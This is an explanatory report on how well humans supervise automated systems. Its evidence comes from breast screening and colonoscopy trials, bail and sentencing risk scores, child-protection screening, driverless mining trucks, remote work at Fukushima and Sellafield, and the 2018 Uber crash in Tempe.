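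A larger team copes better when requests happen to arrive together, but its workload can change quickly. If 25 staff supervise 1,000 machines and each machine makes one 30-second request an hour, the requests create 8.3 hours of work every hour, and staff are busy a third of the time. If each machine instead makes four 60-second requests an hour, the work rises to 66.7 hours, and the company needs at least 67 people. That minimum allows no breaks and almost no slack for random peaks. With 75 people, the average wait would be about two seconds if requests were independent of one another.

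Requests for help often arrive together. A power cut that darkens traffic lights, or a storm that floods several streets, can make hundreds of cars ask for help at once. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 cars each need a 60-second answer at the same moment. The 25 staff, who seemed more than enough for an average of one request per car per hour, can answer 25 calls a minute, so the last cars wait 11 minutes. That delay can't be calculated from the hourly average, and a company that reports only its ratio of vehicles to staff leaves out the figures needed to calculate it.

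Spare staff are expensive. One expert in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* said that remote operation pays only if operators use their waiting time for other tasks, such as monitoring the fleet. But the National Academies warn that competing tasks draw attention away from the automation. An operator also needs time to switch back from another task to the first machine, which makes *I* longer.

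### What simulators leave out

Participants in a simulator face no physical danger, and Trautmannsheimer and colleagues had to exclude one who did not take the driving seriously. Among the rest, the estimated crash rate with slightly delayed, poor-quality video was about 0.28 per drive, which no transport company could tolerate. Real danger might make operators more careful or make them freeze.

The participants were also mostly young, with an average age of about 27 in both the 2019 and 2026 experiments, and had little or no practice at remote driving. Professionals might learn to handle delays that troubled these volunteers. But Trautmannsheimer and colleagues ran their video system on a single workstation, so drivers did not face the sudden changes that occur when a moving car switches between mobile masts.

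The biggest omission is boredom. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues placed one emergency soon after another to keep participants engaged and avoid long waits. They also cut the number of drives from ten to five after their first participant took two and a half to three hours, which they thought was too long. A remote assistant may work a far longer shift in which almost nothing happens, and the National Academies note that people are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected and inconspicuous. A more realistic test would leave someone at the console for six quiet hours and then send one urgent request.

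## Field trials and records: clinics, courts and welfare offices

Field studies avoid the main weakness of the vignette trials with doctors, because in a working clinic or court nobody plants errors in the machine's advice, and the people deciding have usually done the job for years. But a decision often prevents researchers from seeing whether it was right. For example, a defendant who stays in jail cannot show that he would have come back to court, and a growth that a doctor overlooks is not recorded.

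### Breast screening with one reader or two

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for mammograms, and two radiologists traditionally read each one. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial compared this double reading with a method in which software helps decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to one of the two methods.

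In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do. If every scan had previously taken two readings, the new average was about 1.12 readings per scan, so roughly one scan in eight went to two radiologists.

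The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening finds, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it clears. The detection rates in the table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

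| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tested whether screening with AI support was worse than double reading by more than a preset margin of 20 percent. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate with double reading (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI support met the non-inferiority criterion because the upper end of the confidence interval is below 1.20. But the confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial does not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. Lund University correctly reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 with double reading, but a difference of 11 cases could easily be chance (p = 0.41).

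The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031), though most of the gain comes from finding more cancers at screening. Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, or it may be overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

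The European panel thinks a real benefit is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Sensitivity also rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless. Later screening rounds should help answer the question, because if the AI mainly finds cancers earlier, fewer should remain to be found in the AI group.

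Every group in the trial had radiologists. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* quotes Jessie Gommers as saying the results do not support replacing health professionals, since at least one radiologist still reads every scan. The trial therefore cannot test for synergy, and it cannot show how much of the gain came from allocating the second reader and how much from the marks on the images.

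*Performance across different versions* gives a reason to keep the single reader on low-scoring scans. The software version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1 percent of the cancers that screening had found. Under MASAI's rule, the other 13 percent or so would have gone to one radiologist, and removing that reader would have put those women at risk. A newer version gave its top score to 93.5 percent, which halves the number of cancers that depend on the single reader. Both versions also gave the top score to about 45 percent of interval cancers, which were diagnosed after screening had found nothing.

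MASAI succeeded partly because it used software to limit which scans a second radiologist read. A hospital where only one radiologist reads each scan could not reduce its radiologists' workload this way without leaving some scans unread, and the trial provides no evidence on what would happen then.

### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

MASAI measured radiologists' performance while they used the software, whereas *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it. In colonoscopy, the AI points out possible growths while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. Higher rates are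 associated with fewer later cancers and deaths.

Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* that the study covered four Polish centres between September 2021 and March 2022. The centres began using AI routinely in late 2021 and then randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without it.

In examinations without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 percent before the software was introduced to 22.4 percent afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), according to HMP Global Learning Network. Reports of a 20 percent fall express the same drop relative to the starting rate. If the drop is real, doctors working without AI would have missed adenomas they previously would have found in about six of every 100 patients they examined.

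The study was observational, because researchers could not randomly assign patients to the periods before and after the software was introduced. Random assignment in the later period makes patients with and without AI comparable with each other, but not with earlier patients. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

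The unadjusted odds of finding an adenoma fell to 0.73 times their earlier level, and adjusting for age and sex gave a ratio of 0.69, so changes in patients' age or sex do not explain the drop. But the later patients may have differed in other ways, such as how well they had prepared for the examination. Doctors may also have been busier, or may have known that some of their patients would get the AI and some would not.

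Even if the software caused the drop, doctors may have searched less carefully because they had become used to on-screen prompts, rather than because they had lost any skill. They had used the software for only a few months, which is a short time for an experienced doctor to lose an ability. The paper's conclusion refers to a possible effect on behaviour. The remedy depends on the cause, since a reminder might restore a doctor's attention but only practice would restore a lost skill.

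The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, by contrast, describes a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring sign that doctors can learn from the software over time. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a prospective Norwegian trial, notes that evidence on either effect is scarce, and that recent studies in routine care have cast doubt on whether the software raises detection as much as the early randomised trials suggested.

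The Polish result is a warning, but it comes from one before-and-after comparison and is too uncertain to predict how much skill a hospital's doctors would lose. A hospital could measure the effect by having doctors do some examinations without AI and tracking their detection rates. This would also give the doctors the regular hands-on practice that Bainbridge recommended for plant operators.

### Judges who see risk scores

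American courts have used risk scores for years to help judges decide whom to jail before trial and how long sentences should be. A review, *Man and Machine* (2026), concludes that the scores have so far had at most modest effects on these decisions. The best studies suggest several reasons, including that judges often ignore the scores, make many poor overrides, and sometimes want something the scores do not measure.

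In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. Kosuke Imai and colleagues randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the scores and recommendation. Their first analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), describes the study as, to the researchers' knowledge, the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions.

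Nobody can observe how a person who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. But randomising which cases come with the scores makes the people in the two groups alike on average. So if judges with the scores release more people who then stay out of trouble, they must be imposing cash bail needlessly on fewer. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used this reasoning to compare errors in 1,891 cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

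| | Judge without the tool | Judge with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Tool recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |

The judge followed the tool slightly more often after seeing its recommendation, but made just as many errors. The tool would have done worse on its own, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have behaved well without bail. The researchers got a similar result when they gave the same facts to Llama 3, an older open-source language model. The best rule they found for showing the recommendation only where it helped limited it to people with high scores on nearly every risk, and reduced the error rate by only about one percentage point.

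Whether the judge is preferable to the tool depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For missed court dates, the data support preferring the judge if needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as wrongly releasing someone who then fails to appear. For violent crime, the threshold is only 0.35 times as bad as a wrongful release. Below these thresholds, the comparison is inconclusive. The data are interim, covering about 40 percent of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final result.

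Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) reach a much less favorable conclusion about judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), judges there overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release a defendant and 54 percent of recommendations to detain one.

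The economists compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again had the algorithm released the 80 percent it rated safest. To do this, they needed to know how detained people would have behaved if released. Because cases reached judges almost at random, they could estimate this from the outcomes of similar people whom more lenient judges had released.

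Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent, higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. When they overrode the algorithm, 90 percent of judges did worse than it would have, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random.

These better judges resembled the others in age, politics and years of experience, though fewer had worked in law enforcement. Both groups used the facts available to the algorithm in much the same way. The better judges' advantage seems to come from how they used other information. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also released fewer people after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial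 release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

Much of the apparent conflict between the Dane County and mid-Atlantic results may come from how the researchers made the comparison. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the tool's recommendations unchanged, and these called for cash bail much more often than the judge did. A tool can rank defendants well and still recommend bail needlessly in many cases if its threshold is too strict. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, which removed the effect of the threshold and tested only the ranking. A court might therefore do best to keep a tool's scores and change its threshold. The places, judges and tools also differed, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference.

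### When judges want something else

A judge who overrides a risk score may be pursuing another goal rather than making a mistake. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examines Virginia, where courts began using risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent crimes out of prison.

The scores influenced judges. People who scored just low enough for the tool to recommend an alternative to prison were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than people just above the cutoff, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. But judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations for an alternative. Total incarceration for nonviolent crime did not change, and the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

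Age is part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them higher scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had followed the tool completely, the chance of incarceration for young defendants would have risen by 15 points relative to older ones, but it actually rose by 4. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that following the tool strictly would have reduced incarceration overall but increased sentences for the young. Whether the judges' overrides made the system better therefore depends on how much a society values sparing young people from prison.

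This also challenges the mid-Atlantic findings. Stevenson and Doleac expect that reluctance to jail young people also affects bail decisions, which would make judges look worse at prediction than they are. Angelova and colleagues reply that the law in their city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and that the results were similar across age groups. Leniency toward young people is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, although judges may still consider other factors despite the law.

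Discretion can also do harm. In the Virginia courts that responded most to the scores, racial disparities in sentencing grew for two reasons. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

Judges also have to consider how a decision will look. Several told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who goes on to reoffend is worse for a judge than locking up someone who would not have. A recommendation can change that calculation by protecting the judge from blame. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases with and without a recommendation. In borderline cases, recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent.

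Public scrutiny makes judges follow algorithmic recommendations more often without making their decisions more accurate. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a re-election vote, judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain defendants, yet defendants' misconduct rates hardly changed. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon after the vote.

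### Child-protection screeners and employment clerks

A study by De-Arteaga and colleagues of child-protection hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gives a more favourable picture of overrides. Since August 2016, the staff have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. If the predicted risk of a child being removed from home was high enough, the system labelled the case a mandatory investigation, which staff could drop only with a supervisor's approval. A technical fault then caused some scores to be calculated from wrong inputs. The researchers later recalculated the scores correctly and could then check whether staff had followed the wrong ones.

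Staff were particularly good at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher and about 30 percent of the rest. Social workers then opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. These decisions suggest that staff had noticed real risk.

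Staff were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all cases that the system labelled mandatory, and 57 percent of those that should not have had the label. Staff investigated only about 45 percent of cases overall, so the fault still led to many unnecessary investigations of families. De-Arteaga and colleagues found little sign that staff corrected overestimates below the highest scores.

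The recalculated scores are also an imperfect standard. Some differed from the original scores because a file changed after the call, for example when staff identified a different perpetrator, so an investigation could have raised the later score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the fault. The errors were mostly small, so the study is better evidence about moderate mistakes than about a system that fails badly.

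The researchers suggest several reasons why the staff did well. Staff could hear what the caller said and look up the family's records themselves, so they often had the correct information when the software's was wrong. They had learned the job before the score existed. The score also came without an explanation, which may have encouraged them to look at the original records. New staff who have always had the score might do less well, but nobody has yet shown whether they do.

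In Polish employment offices, software sorted unemployed people into profiles that determined what help they could get. A clerk took part in each decision and could change the profile, but clerks almost never did.

The clerks' record is weaker evidence than it first appears. They almost never changed a profile, which could mean that they did not check, that they saw no safe way to disagree, or that the profiles were usually right. Allegheny County's fault produced scores known to be wrong, but Poland has no similar set, so nobody can calculate how many errors the clerks missed. Still, the office could not reasonably count the clerks as a safeguard because of their signatures alone, especially as inquiries and courts have found other automated benefit systems unlawful or wrong.

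### Information, time, feedback and freedom

Useful overrides in these studies usually depended on information that the machine lacked or had wrong. Allegheny's staff had the caller's account and the correct records, and the best bail judges knew about a defendant's drug use or finances. But extra information is not enough, since most of the mid-Atlantic judges had the same kinds of facts and used them to make worse decisions than the algorithm. A court cannot identify the better judges from their years of experience, so it would have to look at the results of their past overrides.

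There is less evidence on time per case because none of these studies varied it. De-Arteaga and colleagues list time to inspect the records among the likely reasons for the staff's success. Software can create such time, as in MASAI, where radiologists no longer had to read most scans twice. They could spend some of the saved hours on difficult scans, though the trial did not measure whether they did. An office that uses software to increase each clerk's caseload leaves less time for each case.

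Feedback is poor in all of these settings, and in courts it is also one-sided. A judge hears about the person who reoffends after release but never learns that someone kept in jail would have behaved well. Judges who rely on this feedback will therefore tend to become too strict, which fits the weaker judges' reaction to unrelated violent crimes. Hotline staff can learn whether an investigation led anywhere, but they learn less about the calls they dismissed. In breast screening, interval cancers show radiologists some of what they missed, but up to two years later, when they may not remember the scan.

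Reviewers also need to be free to disagree in practice, not just formally. Allegheny's staff rejected about a third of the system's mandatory labels even though they needed approval to do so, while Polish clerks rarely used their power to disagree. Freedom to disagree did not guarantee good decisions, since the mid-Atlantic judges overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain and mostly did so badly. To find out whether reviewers help, an agency has to follow up samples of both the cases where they disagreed with the system and the cases where they agreed.

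## Operating records: remote work in mines, nuclear sites and other hazardous places

Moving a worker from a mine or a wrecked reactor to a control room can be worthwhile even if some decisions get worse, because the worker is away from the danger. In a clinic or a court, a reviewer who doesn't improve accuracy is hard to justify. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023) describes an underground mine where a rockfall buried and destroyed a drill that was working by itself. A driller beside it would probably have died. But the supervisors, in a control room elsewhere in the mine, cannot hear the drill, and its sound helps an experienced driller recognise a cavity or a patch of clay.

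A remote supervisor is safer than a person on site but knows less about conditions there. Remote supervision costs more than full automation, but it keeps somebody available for situations the designers did not foresee.

### Driverless trucks and their controllers

Mining companies operated 1,070 driverless haul trucks worldwide in 2022, 706 of them in Australia. Many work in the iron ore mines of Western Australia. About 82 percent of Rio Tinto's trucks there are driverless, and BHP introduced driverless trucks at its Jimblebar mine. Both companies run operations centres in Perth, hundreds of kilometres from the mines.

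NSW Resources' *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant Guideline* uses an international definition of autonomous mode, in which the machine performs all its safety-critical and mining functions without an operator. A person may still give it a destination. An autonomous truck steers and brakes along lanes on a digital map, and stops if it detects an obstacle. A controller watches the trucks and can redirect or slow them, so the controller is on the loop for driving. A colleague called a builder plans their work in the control system.

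Other people stay in the pit to operate the excavators that load the trucks, the dozers that clear spilled rock and the water carts that keep down dust. Screens in their cabs show where the driverless trucks are about to go.

One controller told the researcher Todd Pascoe that 40 drivers used to think for themselves, whereas a single controller now supervises about 25 trucks on average. If each truck needed two minutes of attention an hour, 25 trucks would take up 50 minutes of it. The controller also answers radio calls, handles requests to enter the driverless zone and deals with network failures, which tend to affect several trucks at once. Some companies still make controllers write reports by hand on events the software has already recorded. An experienced trainer told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that "burn-out is a big thing" in the job.

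At Northparkes, an Australian copper and gold mine, a remote operator directly controlled an underground loader to scoop broken rock from a pile that was different every time, then let the loader drive itself on the repetitive trip to the dump and back. One person could run four loaders, but the crews found this too tiring and settled on three.

### What the incident records show

Western Australia's mining regulator publishes short summaries of incidents. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 53 that involved driverless haul trucks between January 2010 and May 2021. In 18 of these, a vehicle with a driver entered a driverless truck's path, and seven of the 18 ended in a collision. In ten others, trucks lost their grip on wet roads. The summaries do not record how many hours the trucks worked, so they cannot show whether driverless trucks are safer than manual ones.

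Company records do allow rates to be compared.

| Record | Trucks with drivers | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Jimblebar, safety incidents per million hours, 2014–2018 financial years | 968 | 866 |
| Rio Tinto, collision near misses per million truck hours | 2.76 | 0.27 |

The Jimblebar averages come from Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, which analysed 998 incidents. By these averages, driverless trucks had about a tenth fewer incidents per hour than trucks with drivers. Yet Haight and Burgess-Limerick, citing the same study, report that the mine's overall rate fell by more than 90 percent, from 590 to 51 per million hours. Both rates are lower than either average in the table, so the rates must have varied widely between years or the researchers calculated them in different ways. The 90 percent fall is a change over time at one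 mine, not the difference between the two kinds of truck.

Rio Tinto's figures show a much larger advantage. At those rates, a mine with 100 trucks, each running 7,000 hours a year, would have about two near misses a year with drivers and one every five years without them. But most of Rio Tinto's driverless sites are in Australia, and Haight and Burgess-Limerick warn that they may differ from its other sites in ways besides automation. Reporting may also differ. In one Western Australian case, the driver of a light vehicle passed within ten metres of a driverless truck and told nobody. The mine found out from the truck's recordings. If manual trucks record less, their true near-miss rate could be higher than the reported one.

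Pascoe and colleagues conclude that driverless trucks changed the mine's risks rather than eliminating them. The most common hazard with manual trucks was a driver's lack of awareness, while with driverless trucks it was the condition of the road, including objects on it.

None of these rates measures injuries, but removing drivers from the cab clearly protects them. In 2018 lightning struck a driverless truck and made a tyre explode, damaging the cab and engine. The same year, another driverless truck slid on a wet ramp and rolled onto its cab side. A driver in either truck could have been hurt. People who still work near the trucks do not get this protection.

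### People in the machines' path

One night in 2014, a controller at the Jimblebar mine sent a driverless truck right at an intersection to loop round to an excavator. According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, the intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground. A water cart was coming the other way, and its driver did not know the truck would turn. The truck, travelling at about 40 km/h, detected the cart too late to stop, and the cart driver suffered minor injuries in the collision. Watching the fleet display more closely might not have helped the controller, who also needed to know that the driver was unaware of the turn.

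A supervisor's divided attention contributed to a collision at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales in May 2019. A trainee supervising three semi-automated dozers from a remote workstation was trying to find a fault on one of them when another reversed into an excavator that had moved into its lane. The dozer kept driving and hit the excavator several times over about 14 seconds, until it lost traction and its control system faulted. The excavator's operator was unhurt. The workstation showed the other dozers only in small side pictures, and no collision-avoidance system was working. An automatic stop on contact would have been a more dependable safeguard than a trainee watching three machines.

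Recovery and repair crews face a different danger, because they have to approach machines that may start moving. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes how two driverless trucks stopped after a communications trailer failed in December 2019. They stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost their connection, and the system was keeping a protective zone around those vehicles. The mine sent two workers to drive the trucks away. Staff mistakenly believed that the trucks themselves had lost their connection and could not restart on their own.

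Staff then switched off the last disconnected vehicle, which removed the zone. The trucks sounded their horns and resumed their previous commands just as the workers were about to board. One worker got into the cab and took control, while the other moved out of the way. No component had failed at that moment. The trucks followed their rules, but the workers had misunderstood which mode the trucks were in.

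The Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015) calls for separating driverless machines from people where possible. Under the code, maintenance procedures should cover physical and virtual barriers around the work area, and emergency crews must understand the system before they enter. The code does not apply to remote operations centres, so it omits conditions there that affect people in the pit, such as the controllers' workload.

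Haight and Burgess-Limerick found that automation increases the need for specialists to maintain sensors, software and electrical systems. A mine that counted only injuries to truck drivers would miss any harm to these workers.

### What a controller cannot feel

Driverless trucks at Jimblebar could not detect a wet road. A human driver would slow down in the rain and might radio a warning to others, but with these trucks somebody had to set a lower speed limit in the system. In March 2019, an unloaded truck there slid into the path of a loaded one during what Fully Loaded's *WA examining autonomous truck collisions* describes as a fast-moving weather system. Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, question whether emergency braking is the best response once a truck is already sliding, even if the truck "operated as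 designed".

Better displays can replace some of the missing information. Northparkes operators could not feel a loader's wheels slipping, so engineers added a sensor that changed the colour of the wheels on the screen. The operators also discovered that the camera shook when the bucket touched the ground, an unplanned cue that helped them judge the bucket's height. But sending everything to the control room can make supervision worse. The operators kept the loader's microphone off because the noise annoyed them, and they had so many minor alarms to acknowledge that at least one operator failed to react to a critical one.

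At Northparkes, designers and operators worked closely together, but many controllers depend on colleagues in the pit to tell them about the road. Moving the controller from the mine to a distant city makes that communication harder. At an automated longwall, where a machine cuts coal along a wide underground face, miners alternate between the surface control room and the mine. Rotation keeps their knowledge of the workplace current and limits their time in a sedentary, mentally demanding job, but it still exposes them to underground hazards on some shifts.

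### One gram of melted fuel

Haul trucks are good candidates for automation because they repeat similar journeys on mapped roads. The work at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan is very different. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) has to remove an estimated 880 tonnes of melted fuel and other debris from three reactors damaged after the 2011 tsunami. In 2024 it set out to collect a first sample of less than three grams from the Unit 2 reactor.

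To begin the operation, workers near the reactor had to line up the pipes that would push a telescopic device through an opening in the containment vessel, the sealed structure around the reactor. They wore protective gear and had little time because of the radiation. TEPCO halted the first attempt in August 2024 when it found the pipes were in the wrong order.

The second attempt began in September. Operators in a separate control room extended the device into the vessel, then lowered a gripper on a cable towards the debris, using cameras to see its position. When the cameras at the tip stopped sending images, the operators could no longer guide the gripper safely, so they suspended the work. TEPCO withdrew the device and crews replaced the cameras.

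In late October the operators picked up a small fragment and drew it back into a sealed enclosure outside the vessel, where workers measured its radiation. The plan was to return it if it was too radioactive to handle, but the reading was well below the limit. TEPCO completed the retrieval on 7 November with a sample of about 0.7 grams, and collected a second, smaller one in April 2025.

Nobody has an accurate plan of the debris, which includes fuel, metal and concrete that melted together. Engineers can practise on a full-size model, but it cannot include objects they have never seen. Two successful retrievals provide very little data for training software, and a jammed device could block the opening that later attempts need. There is also time for human judgement, because a gripper can usually hang still while engineers discuss a picture, whereas a truck approaching a water cart has to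 brake at once.

Sellafield, a nuclear site in north-west England, has similar problems on a larger scale. Its Pile Fuel Cladding Silo is a concrete waste store built in the 1950s with no means of emptying it. Engineers cut openings high in the walls, and operators use a remotely controlled grab to lift waste into shielded boxes. The contents vary and old records are incomplete, so someone has to judge what the grab has picked up. But operators repeat the lifts many times, so Sellafield has more opportunity than TEPCO to automate parts of the job.

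The Sellafield nuclear site has used Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, to inspect areas that are hazardous for people. Software controls the robot's balance and foot placement, while a person decides where it goes and interprets what it finds.

### Bombs, deep water and fire

In bomb disposal, a remotely controlled robot can take the technician's place near the bomb. The British Army introduced one called Wheelbarrow in Northern Ireland in 1972, and by common estimates bombs destroyed hundreds of them. These losses show how often the robots went where an explosion could have killed somebody. Not every lost robot saved a life, however, because technicians without one would have left some bombs alone or destroyed them from a distance.

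In deep water, sending a person may not be realistic. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, oil flowed from a well about 1,500 metres down, far below the reach of working divers. Operators on ships used remotely controlled vehicles to inspect the equipment, and tried and failed to close the safety valves on the seabed. In July they used the vehicles to help install a new cap, which stopped the flow. Remote work made the repair possible, but the weeks of failed attempts show that operators who can reach equipment remotely may still be unable to control it.

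*Robotic firefighting technology contains potential truck fire*, a case in WorkSafe WA's *Incident Summary March 2026 edition* (2026), describes how workers at a mine gave the first warning when they saw what looked like smoke coming from a driverless haul truck. The control room sent the truck to a safe parking place, and the mine stopped operations and set up an exclusion zone. Firefighters outside the zone then used a remotely operated robot to assess the truck and apply firefighting measures, which kept them away from a possible explosion.

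### How much credit remote work deserves

A mine that removes drivers from its trucks usually makes many other changes, which may include building separate roads for light vehicles, restricting access to the pit, installing screens in other vehicles and retraining everybody on site. These measures could prevent collisions even if the trucks kept their drivers. BHP reported 75 percent fewer collision incidents at Jimblebar than at its mines without driverless trucks, but that comparison does not separate the effect of removing drivers from the effects of the other changes. BHP's Western Australian iron ore division also reported a 65 percent fall in potentially fatal events between the 2018 and 2022 financial years, while it was introducing both an anti-collision programme and more automation.

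The claim that remote work protects the people it removes from the site is easier to believe. A person who no longer enters a truck cannot be crushed in its cab, and a driller in a control room avoids the dust and vibration at the machine. The benefit depends on how many hours of exposure the change eliminates, minus any new exposure for crews who install, recover and repair the equipment.

For haul trucks, most of this benefit comes from taking the driver out of the cab, since a controller in an office at the mine is as safe from a truck collision as one in Perth. The Perth office may save travel and make recruitment easier, but it can also weaken contact with people in the pit. The case for remote control itself is stronger for underground loaders and Fukushima's gripper, because people still had to guide part of the work and would otherwise have had to do it in a dangerous place.

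Separating these effects matters more with newer projects. In May 2025 the Chinese energy company Huaneng put 100 driverless electric trucks without cabs into service at its Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia. Recovery workers don't have to climb aboard a truck with no cab to drive it, but someone may still have to approach it when it breaks down. To measure the overall effect, a mine would need to count injuries among everyone on site, per tonne of rock moved as well as per truck hour, and compare these rates with those at a mine that made the same road and access changes but kept its drivers.

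## Operating records and crash investigations: driverless vehicles

Driverless cars share public streets with cyclists, school buses and fire crews, whereas a mine can fence off its roads and train everyone who enters. The cars' supervisors therefore face situations that nobody can arrange in advance. In early road tests the supervisor sat in the car, but companies that now carry passengers without a driver have moved the job to offices that may be on another continent.

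### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over if the software failed, which made her a human on the loop.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unidentified object and a bicycle. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognized that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking to keep the car from reacting to false alarms. The warning sounded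 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving.

Nobody can act on 0.2 seconds of warning, so Vasquez could only have helped by watching the road the whole time. The NTSB found that she had been looking at her phone, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to monitor as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and its managers rarely checked the video from inside the cars.

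Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. A county prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system they may have had little control over. Blaming the operator protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside.

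The term fits Tempe only in part. Vasquez had more control than it implies, because she could have braked at any moment and chose to look at her phone. But Uber decided to have her watch alone at night, with software that would give her almost no warning, even though research going back to the 1940s had shown that people do this kind of watching badly. A prosecution that ends with one operator on probation gives a company little reason to redesign the job.

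### What remote assistants do

Vasquez had to notice the problem herself, whereas a remote assistant usually responds to a request from the car. Seven companies described this arrangement in letters to Senator Markey in February and March 2026. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that Aurora's driverless trucks send a request when human judgement could help, for example at an unusual road closure. The staff can offer only information or advice. If nobody answers, the truck is supposed to make itself safe, perhaps by pulling off the freeway.

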